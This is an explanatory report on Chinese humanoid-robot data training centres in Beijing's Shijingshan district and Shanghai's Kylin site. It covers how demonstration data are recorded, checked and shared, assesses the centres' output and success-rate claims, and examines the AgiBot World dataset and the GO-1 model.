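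The district built the second phase with Leju Robotics, the Shenzhen company that makes the Kuavo humanoid, and it opened in autumn 2025. Beijing Shijingshan's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* (2025) gives its area as 10,000 square metres and lists 16 full-scale mock settings in manufacturing, smart homes, elderly care and 5G. The mock factories copy a production line of the telecoms company ZTE and a workshop of the carmaker FAW. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) reports that nearly 200 trainers and 100 robots were working there by March 2026. The claim that the centre is China's largest is doubtful, because the Wuhan centre and the sensor maker PaXini's site in Tianjin each cover about 12,000 square metres.

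Tashan Technology, a Beijing maker of touch sensors, runs phase three, which deals with touch. Xinhua's *Robot schools in Beijing boost intelligent training for humanoid robots* (2026) includes a photograph of a robot training there on 17 March 2026. One of the company's engineers gives the example of plugging in a USB device and pulling it out. A camera can guide the plug to the socket, but once the two meet, the view is mostly blocked, and only the force on the fingers shows whether the plug is sliding in or jamming against the edge. In Sputnik's *Inside Beijing's Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026), Zhu says two more phases will follow, both to help train large general-purpose robot models.

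The oldest part of the centre has already changed its method. It reopened under a new name in September 2026, after the company Luster and the business incubator Zhongguancun Tongli led its rebuilding. Beijing Daily's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心升级亮相* (2026) reports that it covers about 1,500 square metres, half the original area, and that people in motion-capture suits walk round obstacles and lift boxes there without steering a robot. A manager at the firm that supplied the technology, who has an interest in promoting it, says the data are better, are collected faster and suit any make of robot. The district went from recording robots to recording people on the same site in 17 months, so a city that equips a centre for one method can't count on that method lasting.

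A few weeks earlier, Tashan had opened a "robot kindergarten" with Richard Sutton. Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the results of its own attempts. According to Beijing Daily's *A Kindergarten for Robots to Debut in Shijingshan* (2026), the plan was for robots to explore a room full of objects and correct themselves, with no human to imitate.

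A district-owned company has also joined China Telecom's Beijing branch to launch a platform for selling robot data abroad, Beijing Youth Daily reported in *北京石景山人形机器人数据训练中心全面升级* (2026). Zhu's other customers are industrial companies that want robots for specific workstations, developers of robot models, and data exchanges.

### One recording on the production line

At a workstation in phase two, a 22-year-old trainer, Zhao Ran, steers a robot to open its gripper, pick up fruit from a table and put it in a box. Three cameras on the robot's head and hands film the sequence, while sensors record the joint angles and forces. Few developers could use the resulting file as it stands. CAICT describes six stages between an order for data and proof that the data are useful. Its report covers the whole industry, and the contributors include the company that develops Shijingshan's business park, so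 it is best read as an account of how a well-run data production line should work. The fruit task can illustrate the stages.

The line starts with a decision about what the data are for. A research laboratory usually asks for a certain number of hours and variety of scenes. A company that wants a robot to pack fruit instead sets a target, such as a share of fruit packed without damage, and the centre keeps recording until a robot trained on the data reaches it. The purpose also determines the equipment. Delicate or long tasks justify the cost of steering a real robot. For simple picking and placing, it is cheaper to record a person using a hand-held gripper and a head camera. For dangerous or very rare situations, CAICT suggests simulation.

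During recording, the trainer has to follow a written procedure. CAICT notes that the movements robots need often differ from everyday human ones in both path and speed. Someone folding clothes with a hand-held gripper, for example, has to handle the cloth in a special way, because a model can learn little from the way people normally fold. If two trainers both pack the fruit sensibly but at different speeds or from different sides, the model may learn those differences even though they are irrelevant to the task.

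Next, technicians synchronise the camera images, joint readings and commands, then cut out the unusable parts. They also need to check that the commands match what the robot did. Alibaba's Qwen team ran such a check on RoboMIND, a public dataset from another Beijing centre, and 81 per cent of the recordings made with one type of arm failed, according to CAICT. Some such mismatches may be repairable, but a buyer who counts only the hours of recording would miss them.

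Labelling makes the recording searchable and gives the model words to connect with movements. One centre may cut the fruit recording into the basic skills of reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. Another may write a sentence next to each time stamp. A third may note when a statement such as "the apple is in the gripper" starts and stops being true. Any of these can work, but a developer who buys from all three centres has to translate the labels before combining the data. CAICT puts a centre's daily output at hundreds to thousands of hours, far more than a small team can label, so some centres send the work out to people online. The online retailer JD.com's centre has room for nearly 10,000 of them at once.

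In quality control, staff first have to mask any sensitive details in the recording, such as a colleague's face, a voice in the background or a factory process that the owner wants to keep secret. They then decide whether the recording is good enough to keep, following their own centre's rules. Some centres reject only complete failures and keep a recording in which the gripper approached the apple at an odd angle, while others reject anything that departs from the written procedure.

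The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a separate institution with its own training site of nearly 6,000 square metres, checks each batch of recordings for complete actions, accurate labels, and enough variety in the scenes for a model to cope with new ones. For the fruit, this means checking that the gripper let go of the apple inside the box, that the label "release" starts when the fingers open, and that the batch includes pears, other tables and different light. The variety check only makes sense for a batch, because a single recording has no variety.

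Software does most of the checking at the Shijingshan centre, people review a small share, and faulty recordings go back to the person who made them, according to China Youth Daily's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026). The centre processes each day's recordings overnight and can deliver them the next day. That speed is impressive, but it leaves little time to train a model on the recordings, and the centre's project manager, Liu Lei, says that only the results of such training can define high quality. A reviewer can see that a trainer hesitated over which object to tidy, but can hardly tell by looking whether the next thousand recordings will improve a robot.

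The approved recording then goes into storage. A single run can fill gigabytes, and dozens of robots can add more than a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) a day. Centres tend to keep most of the data on cheap storage and copy the recordings engineers need onto faster machines. Organisation matters as much as space, because engineers may later want to find every recording of soft fruit in poor light.

In the last stage the centre trains a model on the new data, usually together with public data, and runs it on a real robot in the mock setting. If the robot packs apples well but keeps dropping pears, the engineers may find that only 2 per cent of the recordings show pears, or that the two fruits are mixed up in the labels. They then ask the trainers to record more pears, and the process repeats. According to CAICT, some centres lack adequate testing and leave it to the companies that buy their data.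 These centres save money at first, but they find out late, if at all, that they have been recording the wrong things. CAICT expects them to lose their advantage once large numbers of working robots send back data.

### Why a failed attempt may be worth keeping

The case for keeping recordings of dropped cups, as Leju's technical director at Shijingshan wants to do, goes beyond labelling them as failures.

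*The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) judges the quality of a recording by how informative the physical event was for the task and how completely and accurately the sensors captured it. A failed attempt can score well on both. If a cup slips and the file contains the grip force, the moment the cup began to move and the cause, an engineer can learn where the limit lies between holding and dropping it. Fifty successful lifts with a very firm grip would never show that limit. But if the file contains only a video of a cup on the floor, nobody can tell whether the grip was too weak, the cup was wet or the trainer let go by accident. The value of a failure therefore depends heavily on the sensors and on how carefully someone labels it. This is an argument from principle, and the paper's graph of faster learning from richer data is a sketch that is not based on an experiment.

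There is some practical evidence that poor or failed attempts can be useful for training. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model of April 2026 partly on data from robots acting autonomously. It deliberately included actions ranging from good to poor, and CAICT credits this range with improving the model's performance. If each attempt has a quality label, a model can learn what good and poor actions look like, and engineers can then prompt it for good ones. AgiBot and a Shanghai research institute continuously updated a model with data from robots at work. Its average score on the steps of long tasks was almost 50 per cent higher than with ordinary training on demonstrations. The data included successes as well as failures, so it is not known how much of the gain came from the failures.

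Centres have started to save recordings of failures, including the moments before and after and any human intervention to correct them. There is no agreed rule on which failures to keep, and a centre that sells data by the hour has a financial incentive to classify its failures as valuable.

### Six million entries a year

The district's October 2025 announcement puts phase two's output at "over 6 million high-quality data points each year". The building had opened only weeks before, so this can't have been a count of a year's output. China Daily's *China's humanoid robots speed into reality* (2025) more carefully describes the site as "capable of" producing more than six million data entries a year.

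The same article also projects an output of 5,000 hours a month, or 60,000 hours a year. Divided among six million entries, that is an average of 36 seconds each, which is believable because Hou reports that a single record at the centre lasts from seconds to minutes. An entry is therefore most likely one recorded attempt at a short task, such as putting the fruit in the box.

The total of six million entries is also believable. With 100 robots working 300 days, each robot would record 200 entries a day, which takes two hours. CAICT assumed the same daily recording time in its estimate of the data shortage, and the Wuhan centre reports slightly more. Each of the nearly 200 trainers would have to complete about 100 good recordings a day.

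Six million entries a year is a fair amount of data for training robots, but not a vast one. A researcher at AgiBot says in the same article that teaching a robot to pour water used to take over 10,000 good samples, though the company hopes its newer model will need only 1,000. The Shijingshan centre has built more than 600 training scenarios. Dividing a year's entries equally among 600 scenarios would give each one 10,000, enough by the old standard to teach about one skill like pouring water.

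The figure is little use for comparing Shijingshan with other centres. China Daily reports that nearly 70 people at a centre in Zhengzhou, in central China, collect up to 50,000 entries a day. That is over 700 each, seven times the rate in Shijingshan, but if each person records three useful hours per shift, an entry lasts only 15 seconds. Belt and Road News Network reports that what seems to be the same centre has collected more than 150 million "visual data points" from folding clothes alone. If these are single images, taken 30 times a second, they amount to about 1,400 hours from one camera. That would equal 25 years of Shijingshan's output measured in data points, but little more than a week's measured in hours.

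CAICT puts the annual output of all three Shijingshan phases at nearly ten million recordings. At 36 seconds each, that would be about 100,000 hours, but this is a rough estimate because recordings of touch or of a person in a suit may well differ in length.

### A success rate of 95 per cent

The same announcement reports that the robots "have been learning" four tasks with a success rate of over 95 per cent: returning empty boxes to storage, sorting materials, weighing and packing, and packaging products. The tasks took place in the training centre's own mock workplaces. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials or define success.

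The precision of the success rate depends on the number of trials. If the robots succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, the usual margin of error puts the true rate anywhere between about 75 and nearly 100 per cent. If they succeeded in 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 93 and 96 per cent. It is also unclear whether the robots were acting on their own. The sentence mentions VR and motion-capture equipment, so trainers may have been steering them, in which case the figure would measure the trainers' skill and not what a model had learned.

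Even if the 95 per cent success rate came from a trained model and many trials, it would fall short of what a factory needs. A robot that packs 60 products an hour would fail up to three times an hour, and someone would have to stand by to help. A robot with a 95 per cent chance of success at each of the four tasks would complete all four in a row 81 per cent of the time. The headline figure is therefore much more consistent with Zhu's low estimate of how many humanoids are ready for production lines than it first appears.

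The announcement states the success rate separately from its claim that the robots have mastered more than 20 basic skills. Humanoid.guide's *China Expands Humanoid Robot Training Centres* combines the two into a broader claim that robots with more than 20 functions have success rates of about 95 per cent, though it does specify "controlled settings".

It also places Leju's centre in Hebei, the province around Beijing, and other articles name Shijiazhuang, the provincial capital. This is almost certainly a mistake. The 16 settings, six million entries, 20 skills, 95 per cent figure and empty boxes all appear in the Shijingshan announcement, which came months before the articles that mention Hebei. China Daily's *Jinan's first humanoid robot training center begins operation* (2025) counts the Jinan centre, which Leju helped to set up, as the third, after Beijing and Suzhou. China had many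 more than three centres by then, so the count must be of Leju's own, and it includes none in Hebei. CAICT does list a training centre in Shijiazhuang, but separately from Shijingshan. The two names look alike in Latin letters and begin with the same Chinese character, which probably explains the mix-up.

### Recorded hours and usable hours

According to the Shijingshan announcement, developers will be able to use the centre's datasets directly to train general-purpose models. CAICT is much less confident about centres in general, and stresses that not all of the ten million hours it forecasts for 2026 will be usable for training.

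The forecast implies an average of over 140,000 hours per centre, more than twice what Shijingshan's second phase projected. The Beijing humanoid centre could beat that average, with a capacity of 180,000 hours a year, but it has over 150 robots and more than 100 devices for recording people without a robot. Recording people probably accounts for much of the national total. CAICT mentions one company, Lumos, that plans a capacity of a million hours in 2026 using hand-held grippers at training centres. Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reports an AgiBot subsidiary's claim to have gathered over a million hours without robot bodies. Engineers have to convert such recordings before they fit any robot, so these hours are among the furthest from ready.

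The Beijing humanoid centre has delivered far fewer hours to outside customers than its annual capacity would suggest. By September 2026 it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours to them, although they are served by more than 70 per cent of its capacity, according to Beijing Daily's *北京“数据超级工厂”助机器人理解世界* (2026). Seventy per cent of its annual capacity of 180,000 hours is 126,000 hours, over four times what it had delivered. The site was less than a year old and may have spent months getting up to speed, so the difference is not a measure of waste.

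CAICT gives no figure for the share of recordings that become usable data. If synchronising, labelling, privacy checks, quality checks and conversion to the buyer's format each lost a tenth of the material, 59 per cent would remain. If each lost a fifth, about a third would remain, reducing ten million hours to 3.3 million. Centres also use different sensors, recording speeds and definitions of success, so data that pass at one may fail at another. China issued its first industry standard for the quality of such data only in 2026.

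Repetition further reduces the data's value, though it doesn't show up as an error. Shi Mingwei, who is responsible for the Beijing humanoid centre's products, told China Youth Daily that 10,000 hours of high-quality data may matter more than a million hours of repetitive data, and that only part of the huge totals many centres advertise is usable. Shi sells high-quality data, and the hundred-to-one ratio is a figure of speech, but the general point is right. The thousandth recording of the same apple in the same place adds almost nothing, even if it contains no errors.

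Robot makers made similar complaints to Yicai Global in September 2026, saying that the quality of the data they buy is inconsistent. Several companies have set up their own collection sites. Zhang Yufeng, the head of the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, said the mock rooms lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories and shops. Cleaning and labelling the data cannot fix this. CAICT also notes that buyers have few ways to test a dataset before paying for it, so good centres have trouble proving that they are better than the rest.

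Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, takes a milder view. Xi wants robots to score about 70 out of 100 before they enter a real workplace, where further data can raise the score to 90 or more. Customers won't let robots in to learn the first 70, so the training centres are still useful, even if they provide imperfect training.

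## Shanghai: one shared centre for many makes of robot

A company that buys recordings has to consider which robot made them as well as how good they are. The main robot in the second phase of the Shijingshan centre is Leju's 1.66-metre Kuavo, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. A developer with a different robot has to convert the Kuavo recordings before using them, and even then they may not work well. The Kylin training centre in Shanghai set out to address this problem by training robots from many makers side by side.

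Kylin opened on 21 January 2025 in Zhangjiang, a technology district in the east of the city. It belongs to the National and Local Co-Built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center, a public body founded in May 2024, and to the Innovation Center's company, Humanoid Robot (Shanghai). Shanghai Electric (2025) announced that it and nine other companies had signed an agreement to help operate the site. Humanoid Robot (Shanghai) also co-wrote CAICT's report on training centres, so the report's praise for Kylin comes partly from one of Kylin's owners, although the report openly describes how badly data sharing works in general.

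### A hundred robots, but not a hundred kinds

The centre covered 4,600 square metres and had ten mock settings and more than 100 robots when it opened, according to the Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai launches 1st training base for robots* (2025). In April, Global Times' *China's first heterogenous humanoid robot training facility set to put into use* (2025) put the area at over 5,000 square metres and reported "more than 100 types of robots" from over a dozen companies.

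A hundred types would mean about eight different humanoids from each company, which is hard to believe. Sun's *How China's government is supercharging the rise of humanoid robots* describes what is clearly the same place and counts 102 robots from ten companies, which is more plausible. The claim of a hundred types may come from the centre's plans, since Huanqiu reported at the opening that one goal of the first phase was to collect over 100 models.

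The robots start with about 45 basic skills, such as grasping, placing and carrying, and combine them to fold clothes, tidy shelves or clean large equipment in dangerous places. Sun also mentions making beds, washing dishes and welding. A trainer may repeat one action up to 600 times a day. In April 2025 the centre was still testing its systems and could produce 20,000 to 30,000 data entries a day. It expected to reach 50,000 a day in July and to collect more than ten million entries by the end of the year. Producing 50,000 a day would take at least 84 trainers, each doing 600 repetitions.

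The more kinds of robot a centre has, the fewer of those entries there are for each. Ten million entries divided equally among 45 skills and ten kinds of robot come to about 22,000 for each skill on each robot, about twice as many as AgiBot once needed to teach a robot to pour water. With 100 kinds, the figure drops to about 2,200. A shared centre with many kinds of robot therefore depends on recordings from one kind being useful for training another. If they aren't, every new make leaves the trainers less time for the others.

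### The "academy" that opens in July

New Atlas' *Humanoids are heading to school as China readies them for real life* describes a Shanghai training school that will open in July to a "Class of 2026". The school is Kylin, since the district, operator, floor area, 45 skills, 600 daily repetitions and managers' quotations all match the Global Times article of 7 April 2025. That July was almost certainly July 2025, so the "Class of 2026" label is a mistake. Kylin had already been running for months by then, so July was not its first opening but the date when its managers expected testing to end and full operation to begin. It is unclear whether they met that date or the target of ten million entries.

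On 26 July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the innovation centre signed agreements with technology companies and laboratories to cooperate on training centres. China Daily's *Shanghai robotics innovation center signs training agreements with tech companies* (2025) does not name the partners or give the terms, so the agreements are evidence of interest but not of any data being shared.

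The innovation centre added to the confusion at the conference a year later by announcing two more facilities, neither of which is the "academy". China Daily (2026) reported that the centre had launched a demonstration centre with the technology company Huawei, to add model training, evaluation and deployment to data collection. It also unveiled a 6,800-square-metre site for trial production and testing, with a capacity of 2,000 robots a year.

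### Two arms and one cup

Xu Bin, the innovation centre's general manager, told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that robots from different makers vary in their number of joints and the power their motors use, so data from one do not suit all the others. Even a difference in arm length is enough to cause problems.

The flat arm in the Wuhan example has two 30-centimetre parts. With the upper arm level and the elbow at a right angle, it reaches a cup 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 30 above. If a second robot whose upper arm and forearm are 25 centimetres each uses the same two angles, its hand stops 25 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 25 above, about 7 centimetres from the cup.

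For the shorter arm, the elbow formula gives a cosine of (1,800 − 1,250) / 1,250, or 0.44, so the elbow should have bent by 64 degrees, with the upper arm raised 13 degrees above level. The table gives the angles for the cup's starting position and for two points directly above it.

| Height of the hand | Longer arm: upper arm raised / elbow bent | Shorter arm: upper arm raised / elbow bent |
|---|---|---|
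| At the cup | 0° / 90° | 13° / 64° |
| 5 cm higher | 10° / 80° | 27° / 46° |
| 10 cm higher | 20° / 67° | 53° / 0° |

The two elbows differ by 26 degrees at the cup, 34 degrees five centimetres higher and 67 degrees at the top, so an engineer can't fix this by subtracting a constant from every elbow angle. At the top, the shorter arm is completely straight and can't lift the cup any further.

A model trained only on the longer arm learns to match a picture of the cup to that arm's joint angles. On the shorter arm, those angles put the hand in the wrong place, and each error leads to the next. If the second robot's camera sits higher or has a wider lens, the cup also appears in a different part of the picture. The hands may not correspond at all if one robot has a simple gripper and the other has five fingers.

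CAICT reports that a model's performance drops sharply when it moves to a different make of robot, and attributes the drop to differences in the type, precision and sampling rate of the sensors.

### Making recordings fit another robot

The most direct remedy is to describe an action by where the hand goes. "Raise the hand five centimetres" is the same instruction for both arms, and each robot's own software can work out the angles. The essentials fit in seven numbers. Six give the hand's position and orientation, which the equipment already records from the trainer's hand, and the seventh gives how far the gripper is open. Engineers also have to agree on where to measure from, since 30 centimetres above the shoulder is much higher than 30 centimetres above the floor.

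This works well for picking up a cup with a gripper, but the hand's position doesn't show where the elbow is, so a robot with bulkier arms might knock over the next cup on the shelf. One number for the grip also can't describe how five fingers turn a key.

Developers can also remove some of the differences between robots in advance by using the same parts. RDT2, a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, learned from over 10,000 hours of people doing housework with hand-held grippers. The cameras and grippers were the same kind as those on the robots. According to CAICT, the model then worked on different robots without further training, and did better than π0.5 at folding clothes, clearing tables and pulling zips. But this requires every robot to have matching hands and cameras. A centre like Kylin can't easily ask ten competing companies to fit the same gripper, especially if some of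 them regard their own hand as a selling point.

Differences in timing are easier to deal with, provided that the file records them. A hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 2.5 centimetres between readings if the equipment takes 8 a second, but only 4 millimetres if it takes 50. If a model is trained on the slower recordings and then controls a robot that takes 50 commands a second, each command will tell the hand to move 2.5 centimetres, which is about six times too fast. Engineers can avoid this by thinning out the faster recordings to match the slower ones. They can't reliably fill in the slower recordings to match the faster ones, because something may have happened between readings, such as a cup slipping.

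Beijing's economy and information technology bureau has published a list of datasets that Beijing developers want, which gives an idea of what a usable shared file should contain. According to the list, data from mixed robots should come with each robot's dimensions and structure, labels, and a way of converting the format. For delicate work with the hands, every sensor should take at least 30 readings a second, and the sensors' clocks should agree to within 16 milliseconds. That is about half the interval between two readings, so each image should be matched with the right joint position.

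Even perfectly labelled data may come from a different robot than the one a developer wants to use, so developers train in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large mixture of data, ideally covering many robot bodies. If ten robots pick up a cup with ten sets of joint angles, the model may learn what the attempts have in common, such as opening the hand before reaching the cup. In post-training, the model learns from a much smaller set of recordings made on the robot that will do the job. From these, it learns how quickly that robot's motors respond and how far its fingers close.

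Nvidia's GR00T N1 models and Physical Intelligence's π models both use recordings from real robots in post-training, according to CAICT. CAICT also cites an experiment, XRZero-G0, in which a small amount of such data was enough for a model to adapt to a robot's basic controls. So a small company that uses a shared dataset will probably still have to record some demonstrations of its own, but fewer than it would need without the dataset.

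The innovation centre has found simulation easier. Gasgoo's *Shanghai* reports that the centre's free software, Gewu, can train more than 100 different robots with one set of code. Gewu relies on reinforcement learning, so each simulated robot can practise by trial and error in its own body, and no recording has to be transferred between robots. Gewu's success therefore does little to show whether a demonstration on one company's robot will help another's. The centre needs that kind of transfer for its larger ambition, a single "super brain" that could run robots of any make.

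### Branches in other provinces

Xu planned from the start to copy the Shanghai centre elsewhere. At the opening, he forecast that state-level training centres would have at least 1,000 humanoids by 2027. Global Times' *Shanghai rolls out the country's first heterogeneous humanoid robot training ground* (2025) gives the same number as a target for Kylin alone. Xu's version is more plausible, since Kylin would have to grow tenfold to hold 1,000.

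CAICT lists branches in Henan, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shandong and Shaanxi. The innovation centre and Henan Investment Group, a state investment company, agreed in July 2025 to develop the Henan branch, in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. By March 2026 it had 140 robots and 27 settings, according to *Henan facility trains robots to excel in different scenarios* (Shi and Qi, 2026). Together with Kylin's hundred or so, that is about a quarter of Xu's 1,000. The Zhengzhou centre is limited by its staff rather than its robots. A manager said that each robot has a dedicated trainer, but only about 70 people collect data there, so trainers can record demonstrations on no more than about half the robots at once.

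The Zhengzhou branch also has a shop where customers can try the robots and ask for new tasks, such as tidying a wardrobe. The centre then designs a mock setting, trains a robot there and sends it back to the shop for testing. Even basic flower arranging needs dozens of hours of recordings, and teaching a robot to tell flowers, vases and positions apart can take weeks.

Such work would be much more useful if Shanghai and Zhengzhou could use each other's recordings. But if both centres recorded robots folding towels, and trainers folded a towel in half twice at one centre and in thirds at the other, a model trained on both sets would get contradictory examples, even if the robots and tables were identical. Differences in labelling and quality checks would make the data still less consistent. The branches therefore need common written procedures, labels, tests of success and file formats, as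 well as a fast network connection.

They also need to settle who owns the recordings. The site's owner, the robot's maker and the person who performed the task may all have a claim, and CAICT warns that unclear rights could lead to legal disputes. A centre with permission to use a recording may not have permission to share it with five other provinces.

Standards should help with the technical side. The innovation centre is leading a national pilot project, with more than 80 standards planned, from data formats to testing. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved a working group on embodied AI data in February 2026. A Chinese industry standard in preparation would give training centres up to five stars. The rating for general-purpose centres like Kylin would take into account how well they work across several robot bodies.

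But Kylin's network has competition. Guangdong is planning its own, with a provincial centre and branches for particular cities and industries. Zhu Kai's centre in Shijingshan plans to link with sites in Suzhou, Jinan, Hefei and Zhengzhou. AgiBot is building a third network around its own methods. If each sets its own rules, developers could end up with several large datasets that can't be combined. That isn't what Xu had in mind, though it would be an improvement on dozens of small ones.

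### Sites that one company runs for itself

AgiBot's main site is also in Shanghai and, at 4,000 square metres, is not much smaller than Kylin. China Services Info describes hundreds of people there teaching robots to fold clothes, clear tables, pour tea and work at a checkout. CAICT counts more than 200 tasks, in three grades of difficulty, and over 3,000 kinds of object. AgiBot supplies its methods to partner centres around the country, which send back their recordings in a uniform format. It has also published a large dataset, but it decides what to release, and everyone in its network follows its rules.

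Tutor Intelligence, an American start-up, has about as many robots as Kylin, but they are all the same model. Its Data Factory 1, in a former cotton mill in Watertown, Massachusetts, has 100 semi-humanoids called Sonny. The robots began by picking up single items, a common warehouse job, according to The Robot Report. Every recording fits every robot, and if trainers find a better way to grip a box, all 100 can use it. Tutor believes this is the largest site of its kind in the United States. It still needs a great deal of data. On a tour in April 2026, a few days after the robots had started work, chief executive Josh Gruenstein told visitors that collecting enough for industrial use would take several months, Manufacturing Dive reported.

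Apptronik, a Texan maker of humanoids, opened an expanded site in Austin in June 2026. Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) puts the site at nearly 90,000 square feet (about 8,400 square metres). According to a spokesperson quoted in Jones's *Apptronik turns robot simulations into reality* (2026), "hundreds" of robots would work there. All are versions of the company's Apollo 2, some with legs and some on wheels. Apptronik also shares its data collection, but with chosen partners. Recordings from the site help to train Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, and Apptronik has set up similar data collection at Google DeepMind itself, the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO.

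Figure, a Californian company, uses its BotQ factory for development, data collection and testing, and also collects data from robots at a BMW car plant in South Carolina, according to CAICT. In South Korea, LG has similarly converted part of its research campus in Seoul into mock homes and factories for its CLOiD household robot. Germany's RoboGym, which the Technical University of Munich is building with the robot maker NEURA, is closer to a public site, but it has one manufacturer as its industrial partner rather than ten.

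A company with its own site avoids most of the translation work at first. It can change a robot's fingers and the training procedure in the same week, without consulting anyone. But robots go out of date quickly. Apptronik is recording with Apollo 2 while preparing to sell Apollo 3, and expects the old recordings to give the new robot a head start. If Apollo 3 has longer forearms or different hands, the company will face the same problem as Kylin, but between two generations of its own robot rather than between two makers' robots.

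### Why small companies want to share and large ones refuse

The main argument for a shared centre is that it saves small companies money. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a robot firm in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that the training data for a single setting used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, and that a shared base now provides everything in one place. Zhang's firm uses such a base, so this is a satisfied customer's view. Zhu told Huanqiu that companies that train separately work like small workshops and produce data of uneven quality, while a large centre can standardise the process.

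Large companies gain much less. Suppose ten companies pool all their recordings. One has 50,000 hours and the other nine have 5,000 each, and an hour from another make of robot is a fifth as useful as an hour from a company's own. Each small company gains the equivalent of 18,000 hours, raising its effective total from 5,000 to 23,000. The large company gains only 9,000, or 18 per cent, while its nine competitors get most of the benefit of its work. Better transfer between robots would increase everyone's gains, but it would also make the large company's data more useful to its rivals.

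Companies are also protecting their methods. CAICT found that almost every innovative company in the field has built its own collection site, and describes their procedures and standards for movement as their most important accumulated experience. A competitor could learn much of this from a few thousand recordings, including how a company divides a task into steps, how its trainers hold a towel, which mistakes it keeps and how often it moves the cup. The competitor could then record better data of its own without repeating the months of failed attempts that led to those choices.

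A public centre can avoid some of this reluctance because it employs its own trainers and doesn't have to wait for companies to donate recordings. Kylin planned to return data to the makers of the robots it trains, according to Jin (2025) in *China's First Humanoid Robot Training Base Opens in Shanghai*. It also planned to share datasets through OpenLoong, the innovation centre's open-source community, which has four levels of membership. Robot makers therefore have a reason to take part even if they never share recordings from their own sites.

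## Two published datasets and what robots learned from them

Most training centres publish how much data they record, but not what a robot can do after training on it. Two Chinese datasets can be examined more closely, because anyone can download them and their makers have published tests on real robots. The company AgiBot collected AgiBot World at its own site in Shanghai. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center produced RoboMIND with Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

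Neither dataset is a sample of what state centres produce. AgiBot used its own robots and methods, and the first version of RoboMIND appeared in December 2024, before Kylin or the Shijingshan centre had opened. Both teams also trained models on their recordings and looked for the causes of failure, a step that CAICT says some centres leave to their customers. Training robots on an average centre's recordings would probably give worse results.

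### A million demonstrations from one make of robot

AgiBot announced in December 2024 that it would open its dataset, which it claimed was larger and better than Google's, according to Qiao (2024) in *China's Agibot to Make Robot Dataset Open Source*. Google's dataset was presumably Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories and many kinds of robot. AgiBot released the full version of its dataset, AgiBot World, in March 2025. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,001,552 demonstrations of 217 tasks, recorded with more than 100 identical AgiBot G1 robots. Open X-Embodiment has more demonstrations, at least 1.4 million, but they total only about 2,000 hours, compared with 2,976 for AgiBot World.

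Bu and colleagues report that a typical demonstration lasts about 30 seconds, so a million demonstrations would add up to more than 8,300 hours. But the published total of hours gives an average of under 11 seconds. They may have counted the steps of long tasks separately, or left out idle time. If they counted steps, the dataset contains far fewer than a million complete tasks.

The G1 has two arms, a wheeled base, eight cameras and either grippers or five-fingered hands. VR controllers let trainers put the hands into only a few preset shapes, so trainers wore motion-capture suits when a task required moving the fingers separately.

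Before recording a task, the team tried it out and wrote down what a good demonstration should look like. Software checked each recording for missing images, and annotators compared it with the written standard. If a trainer dropped something but still finished the task, the annotators kept the recording and marked the time and cause of the mistake. These recoveries make up about 1 per cent of the dataset. The team also trained models on small batches to see what went wrong. One model made the robot pause for a long time before it moved because the trainers had been pausing. The team changed the procedure and cut out the idle images.

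In a table-wiping test, a model trained on 528 checked demonstrations scored 0.59 out of 1. Adding 482 unchecked demonstrations lowered the score to 0.41. This is only one task, but the result suggests that poor recordings can make a model perform worse.

### One second of movement at a time

Bu and colleagues used the dataset to train a model called GO-1. It receives images from the robot's head and wrist cameras, the robot's joint positions, and an instruction such as "hang the T-shirt". It then predicts the next 30 actions at once, a group that researchers call a chunk. The G1 performs 30 actions a second, so this chunk covers one second of movement.

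Training moves the predicted chunk closer to what the trainer did. But if half the trainers reach to the left of a kettle and half to the right, a model that predicts the average path will steer the robot into the kettle. Many models therefore learn to turn random numbers into one of the paths that trainers used.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) sets out one version of the method, for a robot model from Alibaba. Let *a* be the trainer's action, *ε* a random number and *t* a fraction between 0 and 1. The program mixes the two into

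*x* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*

and the model has to predict *a* − *ε*, the change that leads from the random number to the trainer's action. Suppose the trainer moved the hand 4 centimetres to the right, the random number is −2 and *t* is a half. Then *x* is 1, and the correct answer is 6. If the model answers 5, the program corrects it towards 6.

When the robot is working, there is no trainer's action to mix in, so the model starts from a random number, say −2, and adds the predicted change in four steps. If each step adds 1.5, the result is 4, which matches the trainer's movement. A different random start may lead to the path on the other side of the kettle, but should rarely lead to the middle. GO-1 uses a closely related method.

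GO-1 has an extra stage that lets it learn from videos that have no joint readings. One part of the system compares two images taken a moment apart and summarises the change in a short code. GO-1 predicts this code first and then the robot's movements, so videos of people can help it learn the first step.

### How a millimetre grows to 16 centimetres

Each chunk starts where the last one left the hand, so errors carry over. If a task takes 30 seconds and each one-second chunk adds a new error of 1 millimetre, the hand's final error depends on how the model behaves when the hand is slightly out of place.

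If the model is equally accurate everywhere, the errors add up. But if it is less accurate in unfamiliar positions, the existing error might grow by a tenth each second, so that an error of *d* becomes 1.1*d* + 1 a second later. A model that has learned to correct itself might instead remove a fifth of the existing error each second, which gives 0.8*d* + 1. At these invented rates, the error grows faster and faster without correction but levels off at 5 with it.

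| Time | Errors add up | Errors grow by a tenth | Model removes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 mm | 16 mm | 4 mm |
| 20 seconds | 20 mm | 57 mm | 5 mm |
| 30 seconds | 30 mm | 164 mm | 5 mm |

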